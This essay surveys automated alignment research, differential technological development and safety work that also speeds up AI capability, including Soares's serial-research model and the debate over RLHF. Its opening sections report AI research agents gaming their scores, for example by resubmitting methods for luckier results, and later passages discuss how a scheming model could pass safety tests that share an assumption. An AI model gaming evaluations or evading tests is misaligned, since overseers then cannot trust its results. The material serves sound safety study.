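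The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which they had used to develop it. Their second-best method made the results on code worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report trying one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers think agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts, but hadn't predicted any of them.

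In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they tried used about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

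Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on them. If a method closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and made no progress on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This made it hard for agents to succeed by fixing only the easiest case. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents.

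The agents' top method improved the result on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues had collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was probably partly due to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

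A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence of what more determined agents would do.

In a smaller trial, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. If this result holds up, AI can do much of the work of reducing known faults, as long as somebody has built good tests for those faults.

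The experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI agents doing research need human direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents made much more progress when each began with a different, vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with a specific human idea against 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and found no real difference. However, all 60 runs began with a survey of published research. In a separate test on sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of the gap with the survey and 21% without it, though this was a single run.

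This fits Nesov's view that unfinished human research can still be useful to AI. It also somewhat supports the worry about entrenching mistakes, because the agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. For two other faults, they changed technique when another scored better. A theory of agency has no score, so AI researchers who started from a mistaken one might never discover the mistake.

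### Delegating only what people can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people judge whether it is any good.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Look at the score | Making a model less sycophantic on a benchmark |
| Ordinary science | Repeat experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Finding out when a model pretends to share its developers' goals |
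| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding what would show that a model is safe to deploy |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, because people have a good record of judging them. Automated researchers could then run a huge number of experiments on better ways of checking conceptual research, such as having AI systems debate a claim in front of a human judge.

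Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Assessing a model's safety requires judging how well laboratory tests of honesty predict honesty in the real world, and combining many results into one estimate of the risk. Human judgement about both is unreliable, so people can't train an AI to do them well simply by rewarding answers they approve of.

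Combining results is difficult because they may share a mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals of its own. A safe model passes every test, while a scheming one has a one in three chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a model that passes ten of them has only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of being scheming. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming model pass them all, that chance rises to about 1 in 11. Running a hundred more tests with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

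Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI can also produce more research than people have time to read, and might eventually use arguments that nobody can follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in AI safety people might discover them only after deploying a misaligned model.

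Carlsmith disagrees most with Bowkis and colleagues about how much people can infer from work they can check. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade, to predict how it will do on problems they can't. Bowkis and colleagues reply that such a prediction is only as good as the grading. If a test of honesty doesn't really measure honesty, an AI that learns to predict the test's results hasn't learned to recognise honesty.

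Interpretability research has already had this kind of problem. According to *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, researchers could get impressive results by explaining 40–60% of what a model was doing on a task, although the parts that matter for safety might appear only after explaining 99% or more. Other researchers eventually objected and the field changed course, but AI agents could have produced thousands of similar papers before anyone objected.

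People should therefore develop ways to evaluate research before they delegate it to AI. Suppose AI could solve a problem in a month, but people need two years to develop a reliable way to check the answer. If they start on the check two years before the AI arrives, they will have an answer they can trust a month after it arrives, instead of two years after.

AI may not help much with this at first. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) thinks AI agents will soon be able to run most safety experiments, but groups benchmark design with conceptual research and says it is often the hardest part. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) makes a similar point about definitions. Someone has to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it, and then judge whether the test captures the original worry.

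This also affects how to begin the theories that Nesov wants to pass on. A computer can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is about the right thing. A theorist with only two years to spend on agent foundations would probably help more by working out what a correct theory must explain, and how to recognise a wrong one, than by completing the theory's first few steps.

People will need to test the AI systems that do safety research as well as the results they produce. In April 2026, alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* said they knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Bowkis and colleagues propose building tests from questions whose answers somebody already knows. One way is to give an AI the notes from a finished research project and see whether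 it reaches the right conclusion. The project has to be more recent than the AI's training data, so people would need to keep finding new projects.

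## Differential technological development

People preparing for a dangerous technology can try to influence when it arrives and to make the protection against it arrive first.

The practice may be much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, were the first to try it. They developed and taught methods of defending cities, and helped cities under attack, to make wars of aggression impractical.

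### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that nobody can completely ban a technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, because a little illegal production does little damage. But a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that can copy themselves in the wild could end humanity.

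Governments and funders can partly control how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that "ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

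Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the idea into a principle about the relative speed of different technologies. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the main passages and a 2019 definition that gives most weight to technologies that raise or lower existential risk.

The argument for the principle has four premises:

1. Technologies differ in their effect on risk.
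2. The order in which they arrive affects how much harm they do.
3. People can foresee these effects well enough to know which order is better.
4. People can change the order.

Few people dispute the second premise. Sandberg points out that nothing forced people to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines, and that having vaccines first could have prevented massive epidemics in the New World. But a protective technology has to be in use, not just invented, before the danger arrives. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks, fitted them many years late, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

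### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom also proposed the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless people more or less stop doing research and development, they will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

History offers some support. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flying with airscrews, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

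Sandberg adds a reason to expect this pattern, an effect that he, Bostrom and a colleague call the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many groups can develop a technology alone, the group with the most favourable view of it decides for everyone. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmful technology to be worth developing. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With fifty, it is 92%.

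If the conjecture is true, cutting funds for a dangerous field can look pointless, because someone else will do the research. Bostrom noticed that scientists often raise this objection to cuts but almost never to increases, although extra money would be just as pointless if the work would happen anyway. They may be biased towards their own funding. A country might also want the benefits of being first with a harmful technology if it expects to suffer the harm anyway.

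Bostrom replies that the conjecture covers only whether a technology arrives. It can still matter a great deal when the technology arrives, who develops it, and in what circumstances.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose a dangerous technology and the protection against it are both certain to arrive, independently of each other, and that each is equally likely to arrive at any moment until it does. If the average wait is P years for the protection and D years for the danger, then

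chance that protection comes first = D / (P + D)

average time in danger without protection = P² / (P + D)

The second formula counts the time in danger as zero when the protection comes first. The waits in the table are invented.

| Policy | Average wait for protection | Average wait for danger | Protection first | Average time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 years | 10 years | 50% | 5 years |
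| Speed up protection | 5 years | 10 years | 67% | 1.7 years |
| Slow down danger | 10 years | 20 years | 67% | 3.3 years |
| Speed up both | 5 years | 5 years | 50% | 2.5 years |
| Slow down both | 20 years | 20 years | 50% | 10 years |

Both technologies eventually arrive in every row, as the conjecture predicts, but the time without protection ranges from under two years to ten. Speeding up the protection improves the order of arrival as much as slowing down the danger does, but it leaves half as much time unprotected, because people also get the protection sooner in the cases where the danger comes first.

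Slowing all technology down looks bad in this model. That fits the principle's origin, since according to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. But the model leaves out laws and institutions, which would have more time to develop in a general slowdown. And if a disaster would follow as soon as the dangerous technology appeared, only the order in which technologies arrived would matter.

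A separate problem with speeding everything up is that it may not improve the long run. *Differential technological development* quotes a thought experiment by Paul Christiano in which the world of 1900 replaces the world of 1800. People would have had a much better nineteenth century, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Developing technologies in a better order, however, could determine whether humanity has a long-term future.

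Bostrom may also have been too pessimistic about bans. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, compares them to house locks, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. Opponents of nuclear power seem to have stopped or greatly delayed some types of reactor by making them expensive to develop, without outlawing them. Nielsen also discusses ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. A ten-year delay may be plenty for someone who only wants to change the order in which technologies arrive.

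### Related ideas

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the principle from technologies to ideas. In a definition quoted by the research group Convergence Analysis, they described "differential intellectual progress" as putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. They thought a good outcome from superintelligence would depend on first solving some problems in decision theory and the theory of value, and people wouldn't ordinarily call the solutions technologies. The theories of agency that Nesov wants people to begin and AI to finish also belong in this category.

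Brian Tomasik uses the same term in the Foundational Research Institute's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He thinks technology as a whole tends to increase risk, and tentatively suggests speeding up social science and cosmopolitan attitudes relative to it. Bostrom's original version does not cover this suggestion, because it only compares technologies with one another. Convergence Analysis uses "differential progress" for a still broader category, which could include the spread of democracy to countries where everyone already knows what democracy is. Bostrom has since broadened his version too, and by 2019 he was counting institutional designs and ideologies as technology.

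*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the principle for governments and research funders. It sorts protective technologies by how they work.

| Kind of technology | How it reduces risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the dangerous technology | Capturing the carbon from a power station |
| Defensive | Protects people without modifying the dangerous technology | A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
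| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

For AI, a training method that prevents deception would be a safety technology, and software that withstands hacking by AI would be a defensive one. A safety technology protects people only if every developer of dangerous systems uses it, while a defensive technology also works against developers who refuse to cooperate. Nielsen considers the reliance on every developer's cooperation a gap in ordinary alignment research, because an enemy can still build an unaligned AI after you align your own.

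Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to generate options, which governments should then weigh against their other priorities. They renamed it in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" ("d/acc") in the essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). Buterin wants to speed up defensive technologies but worries more than Bostrom does about who would decide what to slow down. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy, and Buterin prefers defences that people can use without having to trust a central authority. The difference is clearest for surveillance, which Bostrom listed in 2002 among the technologies to pursue vigorously because it would help governments enforce rules. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and many people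 regard it as a tool of tyranny.

### Three meanings of "slower"

People who want a technology to develop more slowly may want different things. MichaelA (2021) distinguishes three in *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, and a reader called tessa gave a biotechnology example of each.

Tabletop machines that print DNA should become cheap only after there is a good way to screen what people print. How many years that takes doesn't matter in itself. Delaying the machines helps only if it changes the order in which the two arrive. It achieves nothing if the screening will be ready first anyway, or if the delay would hold up the screening just as much.

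**A more gradual course.** Developing a technology gradually gives people more warning and more time to work once they know roughly what it will look like. This reduces nearsightedness, while an equally long delay followed by a sudden jump would not. For example, releasing gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) in small steps would let people see how they work in practice.

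**A later date.** Some scientists want to postpone the editing of human embryos so that society has time to agree on rules. A delay leaves time for many kinds of protection, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It is a less precise remedy than developing technologies in a better order, but also less fragile, because it doesn't depend on picking the right protective technology, though it does depend on people using the time.

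These aims can conflict, because delaying AI might make its arrival more sudden. If AI software advances later, computer chips will have improved in the meantime, and a breakthrough could then lead to a much larger jump in what AI can do.

The three aims also call for different policies. Someone who cares about order might fund the protective technology, or persuade developers to slow down whenever safety research falls behind. Someone who cares about gradualness would want outsiders to see what happens inside AI companies, so that they notice a jump when it happens. Most proposals for pacing AI development serve more than one of these aims.

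### Technologies that help both sides

The first premise, that technologies differ in their effect on risk, is obviously true of flame-retardant building materials and nerve gas. Nielsen objects that well-informed people disagree about many cases in between. Some people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they could help people keep up with superintelligent AI. Others found them just as obviously offensive, because companies or governments could use them to influence people's thoughts. A country with a shield against nuclear missiles might be more willing to strike first, even though the shield sounds purely defensive.

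Even vaccines can help an attacker. A country that had secretly vaccinated its own population against a disease could release it with less fear of the consequences. Nielsen still thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk overall, though perhaps not if a country develops them as part of a biological weapons programme.

A vaccine platform, a technique for making vaccines against many diseases, is a harder case when the technique itself is dangerous. Scientists have proposed vaccines made from modified viruses that would spread by themselves among wild animals. These would be a cheap way to stop a disease before it reached people, but learning how to make an engineered virus spread could also help someone start a pandemic. Sandberg suggests delivering the vaccine without a virus or, if a virus is necessary, making changes that the virus can't pass on. Experts can compare these designs without deciding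 whether vaccine platforms in general are good or bad. This won't settle every disagreement, but it gives them a narrower question.

AI tools that find flaws in software help attackers and defenders in the same way. Bostrom called developments that help both sides equally "neutral", except when responsible countries make them first. That exception matters a lot for these tools. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each search with the tool has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw.

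| Who searches first | Flaws left when attackers search | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 60 |
| Defenders, once | 40 | 24 |
| Defenders, three times | about 6 | about 4 |

For the last two rows, defenders must have repaired the flaws as well as found them. If they need a month to write the repairs and most users take another two months to install them, the defenders need the tool three months before the attackers get it. If both sides get it on the same day, the attackers can use 60 flaws until the repairs are installed.

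So one technology can be protective or dangerous depending on who has it first, and a developer can apply the principle by giving defenders early access. But a head start doesn't help protect industrial machines that never receive updates, and a rival might release an equally good tool within the three months. In the longer run the tool should favour defenders, since programmers can use it to search new software before they release it.

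Superintelligence is the most awkward case. In the paper that introduced the principle, Bostrom recommended developing it early, reasoning that people would have to face its dangers eventually and that it could help them against other dangers in the meantime. In particular, it could speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and an adequate defence. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

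Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether they classify technologies by whichever danger they currently hear most about, which in 2002 was nanotechnology. But Nielsen is also coming to think that people may need superintelligence to develop the defences. If the classification of such an important technology can change this much, funders should check their classifications regularly and ask people who disagree with them. Safety research needs the same scrutiny because some of it also advances capabilities, and Nate Soares has raised an objection about this.

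### Foreseeing the better order

Nick Beckstead set out the case for modesty about the third premise in 2015, in GiveWell's *Differential technological development*. The Open Philanthropy Project, which funded science and work on global catastrophes, wanted to know whether faster progress in AI would make human extinction more or less likely. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But if safe AI would remove most other risks, faster progress would shorten the time people are exposed to them.

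Beckstead built a simple model from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks. AI arriving a year earlier would then remove about 0.16 percentage points (14/85) of other risk.

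Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the risk. If it takes 20 years of research to halve the risk from AI, each lost year adds 2.5/20 = 0.125 points, so faster AI makes extinction slightly less likely. If it takes ten years, each lost year adds 0.25 points, and faster AI makes extinction more likely. The break-even point is about 15 years, and nobody could have distinguished 15 years from 20 with any confidence.

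People's estimates of the risks matter just as much. Tomasik commented that AI seemed about ten times as dangerous as everything else combined. On that view, arriving a year earlier does harm if it increases the risk from AI by more than about 0.1% in relative terms. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and listed many things the model left out, such as which country would develop AI first. GiveWell reported that the Open Philanthropy Project would generally presume that technological progress is good, but would put some effort into looking for strong exceptions.

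People have often been wrong about what an invention or a piece of research would lead to. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible and answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing work on surfaces that don't reflect radar. American engineers translated it and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

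The British historian of science David Collingridge described a more general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could still change its course fairly easily but don't know enough about the harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it and change has become difficult. If Collingridge is right, people may be able to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, but not both at the same time, which is a serious objection to differential technological development.

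The dilemma isn't equally severe everywhere. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have tended to manage a risk better when they understood what would cause the harm, even if the technology itself was new. Sandberg names three situations in which prediction is easier:

- The danger follows from what the technology is. Physicists knew how much more energy a nuclear reaction releases than a chemical one long before anybody built a bomb.
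- The technology improves in small steps. Once language models could write passable text, people could predict that better ones would produce better scams.
- The technology spreads slowly. Engineers had decades to watch car accidents and invent airbags.

Quantum-resistant encryption is a good example of escaping the dilemma. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today. Cryptographers know this from the mathematics, so they have been developing replacements without waiting for the machine. But somebody can store an encrypted message now and read it once the machine exists, so the replacement has to arrive as many years before the machine as the message needs to stay secret.

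AI as a whole is a much worse candidate, since Sandberg considers general-purpose technologies particularly hard to evaluate. Sandberg's best reply is that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree about what would make it safer. As Beckstead's model would lead us to expect, two researchers might never agree on whether faster AI makes extinction more likely, but they could still agree that a reliable test for deception should exist before AI does most AI research. It therefore takes less foresight to choose which protective technologies to speed up than which dangerous ones to slow.

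### Changing the order in practice

Even if everyone knew the right order, companies might have no reason to follow it. Nielsen thinks markets supply safety very well when customers suffer the harm quickly and visibly. The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered after three of them crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets supply safety poorly when the harm falls on other people, takes years to appear, or is hard to measure.

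AI companies have a commercial reason to stop coding agents from faking test results, because affected customers will complain or leave. They have less commercial reason to prevent an AI takeover, because that risk falls on everybody, including people who have never bought anything from them. Funders can therefore do the most good by paying for protective research that no customer will demand.

The other obstacle is that attempts to hold technology back often fail. Sandberg reviewed a number of them, including these:

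| Technology | Attempt to restrict it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Largely failed, because people can copy code so easily |
| Embryonic stem cells | US limits on federal funding from 1996 | Research continued with private and state money |
| Weather modification for war | International treaty of 1977 | No militarily useful version exists |
| Blinding laser weapons | International protocol in force since 1998 | Little interest, though militaries have weapons that dazzle |
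| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | Successful, apparently because few people want it |
| Nuclear weapons | Control of materials, and political pressure | Limited spread |

None of the restrictions Sandberg reviewed was fully effective. They worked best when the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide. Some of the successes are weak evidence that a ban can change timing, because weather modification was already unreliable and cloning had few customers. Nuclear weapons are better evidence, because many governments could have wanted them and building them takes materials that are hard to obtain.

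By these criteria, the prospects for slowing AI are mixed. Training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But the demand for AI is huge, no single authority can decide for all the companies and governments involved, and anybody can copy a model once its developer has published it. Slowing the training of new models therefore looks much more feasible than controlling those already published.

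There is better evidence that people can speed technologies up. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more, though each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent, because its supporters developed it over decades as a substitute for fossil fuels, even though it was far too expensive to compete at first. The price of a solar panel then fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold increase) would reduce the price to about 11% of the original (0.8^10).

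Early buyers who paid too much for solar panels made them cheaper for everybody later. We can't infer from this how many years sooner cheap solar power arrived, since some of the demand would have come anyway. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that it is "sometimes viable" to foresee a technology's effects and to change when it arrives. In their summary of the work, they add that differential technological development can still be useful after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Solar power is an example, since fossil fuels had already been in use for centuries.

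Speeding up protective technologies has a further advantage, the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Holding back a dangerous technology requires everyone who could develop it to refrain, whereas a single funder can start work on a protective one. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of seeing the value of a project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 89%. Researchers also resist cuts to their own field much more than new money for a neighbouring one, unless they think the two are competing for the same budget.

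However, money can't buy every kind of protection. Sandberg draws on earlier work on "technological fixes", which found that they tend to succeed under three conditions. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to tell whether it works without much controversy, and there should already be a basic technology to improve. The new encryption meets all three. A method of aligning superintelligence would act on the cause, and researchers can already build on the methods used to train today's models. But people still don't agree on how to tell whether a model is aligned.

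## Research that advances both safety and capability

Much safety research also makes AI more capable, so it can't simply count as protective technology. If researchers find a better way to get a model to do what people ask, the model becomes safer but also easier to sell. The sales pay for larger models, which bring the anchor date closer.

People who do research that advances both safety and capability often argue that it is good on balance if it advances safety more than capability. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this test treats all safety research as interchangeable. He argued that some safety research has to happen in sequence, and that if advancing capability leaves fewer years for it, labour saved on other safety research can't make up for the lost time.

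### Soares's toy model

Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them all in five years. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 consecutive years. Four people could work on these in parallel, but adding more people would not finish any chunk in less than 25 years.

If AI is 26 years away, the researchers have a year to spare. Suppose somebody finds a way to finish all 900 person-years of parallel work immediately, but doing so brings AI two years closer. This easily passes the ratio test, but it leaves only 24 years for work that takes 25, so the effort fails.

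The general condition has two parts. If AI arrives in T years and n people are working on safety, the research can be ready only if

longest chain of dependent steps ≤ T

total work ≤ n × T

Suppose there are n safety researchers, and a project does s person-years of safety work but brings AI c years closer. Each researcher loses c years, so the project eases the shortage of labour if s is greater than n × c. It eases the shortage of time only if it also shortens the longest chain by more than c years. The ratio test covers only the first condition.

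The table shows a project that does 400 person-years of parallel work but brings AI two years closer, from 26 years away to 24. The total is still 1,000 person-years.

| Researchers | Longest chain | Without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 years | Fails: 780 person-years available, 1,000 needed | Succeeds: 720 available, 600 needed |
| 30 | 25 years | Fails: too little labour | Fails: the chain doesn't fit |
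| 50 | 20 years | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 50 | 25 years | Succeeds | Fails: the chain doesn't fit |

In every row, the project adds far more safety work than the 100 person-years lost (two years of 50 people's time). In the first row, where people are scarce and the chain has time to spare, the effort succeeds only because of the project. In the last row, the project causes an effort that would have succeeded to fail.

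The model's result is so stark because it assumes that everyone knows the date and that there is only one year to spare. If the date is uncertain, the chance of finishing in time falls gradually as the date moves closer. On the even mixture of the 20% and 5% timelines, a five-year chain has a 55% chance of being in time. Bringing every possible date two years closer lowers that to 45%, while bringing it one month closer lowers it by about half a percentage point. A project that brings the date a month closer is therefore still worth doing if it makes the research about 1% more likely to work once it is finished. One commenter asked Soares for this sort of calculation, arguing that nearly everything people do affects timelines a little and that other effects are often much larger.

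Capability research also has a longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If AGI needs ten more years of sequential work, a safety researcher who does some of the parallel work for AI companies may not bring AGI closer. Another commenter raised this possibility but suspected that Soares thought AGI needed little further sequential work. If larger models and more experiments are enough to reach AGI, almost any useful contribution brings it closer.

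### Which research has to happen in sequence

In 2014, Ord gave a small and uncertain role to serial depth, the extent to which research steps must happen one after another. Soares treats it as the main constraint. His rule of thumb is that research observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel, because many people can make observations at once, while research that depends on having the right concepts is mostly serial.

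The examples come from mathematics and physics. Soares doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without years of rethinking the basic concepts. A field often begins with slightly wrong concepts. A new generation learns the subject through them, sees what is wrong and replaces them. If alignment needs three such rounds, completing them even in 25 years would be fast.

A commenter objected that theoretical work is almost the only kind that has to be done serially, and that engineering goes much faster in wartime, when governments put more people on it. A defender of Soares's view replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would look like even in principle. The defender added that many engineers can help once somebody has worked that out.

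This reply assumes that safety needs a theory. People might instead get by with practical methods that work on AI of about human ability, then use that AI to develop methods for the next generation. The chain would then be many short steps, each of which has to be ready before the next model. Soares's 25-year chunks describe the problem well only if the practical methods eventually stop working and only theory can replace them.

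Some serial research also can't start until capable models exist. One commenter's example was that small image-recognition networks trained on handwritten digits learn features nobody can interpret, while larger ones trained on photographs learn features people mostly can. Capability research could therefore help by letting such serial work start earlier. But Byrnes's objection to hurrying towards the endgame also applies here if the useful model and the dangerous one both arrive earlier by the same amount.

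Soares later made a broader argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He argues that most research that helps people direct an AI's aims probably also helps them make it more capable, and that a science of AI would make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment. That would make it hard to find safety work that passes even the ratio test. Soares still regards alignment research as humanity's best hope, and he advises researchers to be careful about publishing rather than to stop. He reasons that an unusual theory probably won't speed up AI, but if it does, it could do so by years. A mainstream result is more likely to advance capability, but someone else would probably have found it a few months later.

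### Do more researchers shorten the chain?

In a companion piece, Soares claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people wouldn't finish the work in a quarter of the time. Whenever someone with real vision joins the field, they start in a new direction. Soares didn't think that Paul Christiano's research programme sped up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, or that any of three later researchers sped up either programme. Assistants and good support might double one leader's pace. But if every approach takes 30 years to succeed, starting more of them wouldn't bring the first success closer.

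Several readers answered that the approaches wouldn't all take the same time. Suppose each takes 30 years on average but is equally likely to succeed in any year until it does. With n independent approaches, the average wait for the first success is 30/n years, exactly as if everyone had shared one project perfectly. Another reader pointed out that Soares is still right if every approach has a minimum length. If each takes at least ten years and then another 20 on average, the wait for the first success is

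10 + 20/n years

Pursuing one approach takes 30 years on average, pursuing ten in parallel takes 12, and pursuing a hundred takes 10.2. Adding researchers removes most of the delay caused by bad luck, but it doesn't shorten the minimum time the research takes.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) developed a model for the US Air Force of how many competing projects to run. It supports running several in the early stages of development, when they are cheap, especially if the technical advance sought is large. Alignment theory is cheap and the advance it seeks is very large, so the field's leaders may be right to all go in different directions.

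Other replies blamed the researchers' habits. People in the field enjoy reinventing ideas in their own terms, while academic journals force authors to build on earlier work. Good researchers are also often poor managers, so Soares's failed attempts to get several leaders to work together may be weak evidence of what an experienced manager could do. Even failed approaches teach researchers about the problem, so the next person can start further along.

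These are good reasons to expect some benefit from having more researchers, but many of them work on other problems. *PSA*, by two AI safety researchers, found little work that unarguably tries to solve superintelligence alignment directly. Most of the field approaches it indirectly, if at all.

### Research on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research that also improved the product. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers they would rate highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. A few months after that, in 2023, he defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

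Christiano saw RLHF as a first step toward more ambitious proposals that also train a model on expensive human judgements, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought that even the basic version was impractical, so they had little interest in its deeper problems, like an AI learning to mislead the people rating it. Researchers had to build the basic version before they could study how it fails.

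Christiano also thought RLHF had done little harm by speeding up AI progress. OpenAI could have got much of the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and companies would have developed RLHF eventually. Holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

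A critic in the comments thought ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano replied that if total investment in AI was $200–500 billion, as the critic believed, another $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. Including other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer.

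The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went towards AGI. After ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by another 50%. Applying both changes to Christiano's one or two weeks gives 4.5 to 15 weeks. On the mixed timeline, that would lower a five-year chain's chance of being in time by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The critic also worried about a less likely but much larger effect on the race between companies, which these figures leave out.

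It is harder to say how much of the harm RLHF caused. Some commenters attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and simple chat window. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF, and which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it hardly seemed fit to sell. The claim about Bing's training was a guess, so the example is suggestive at most.

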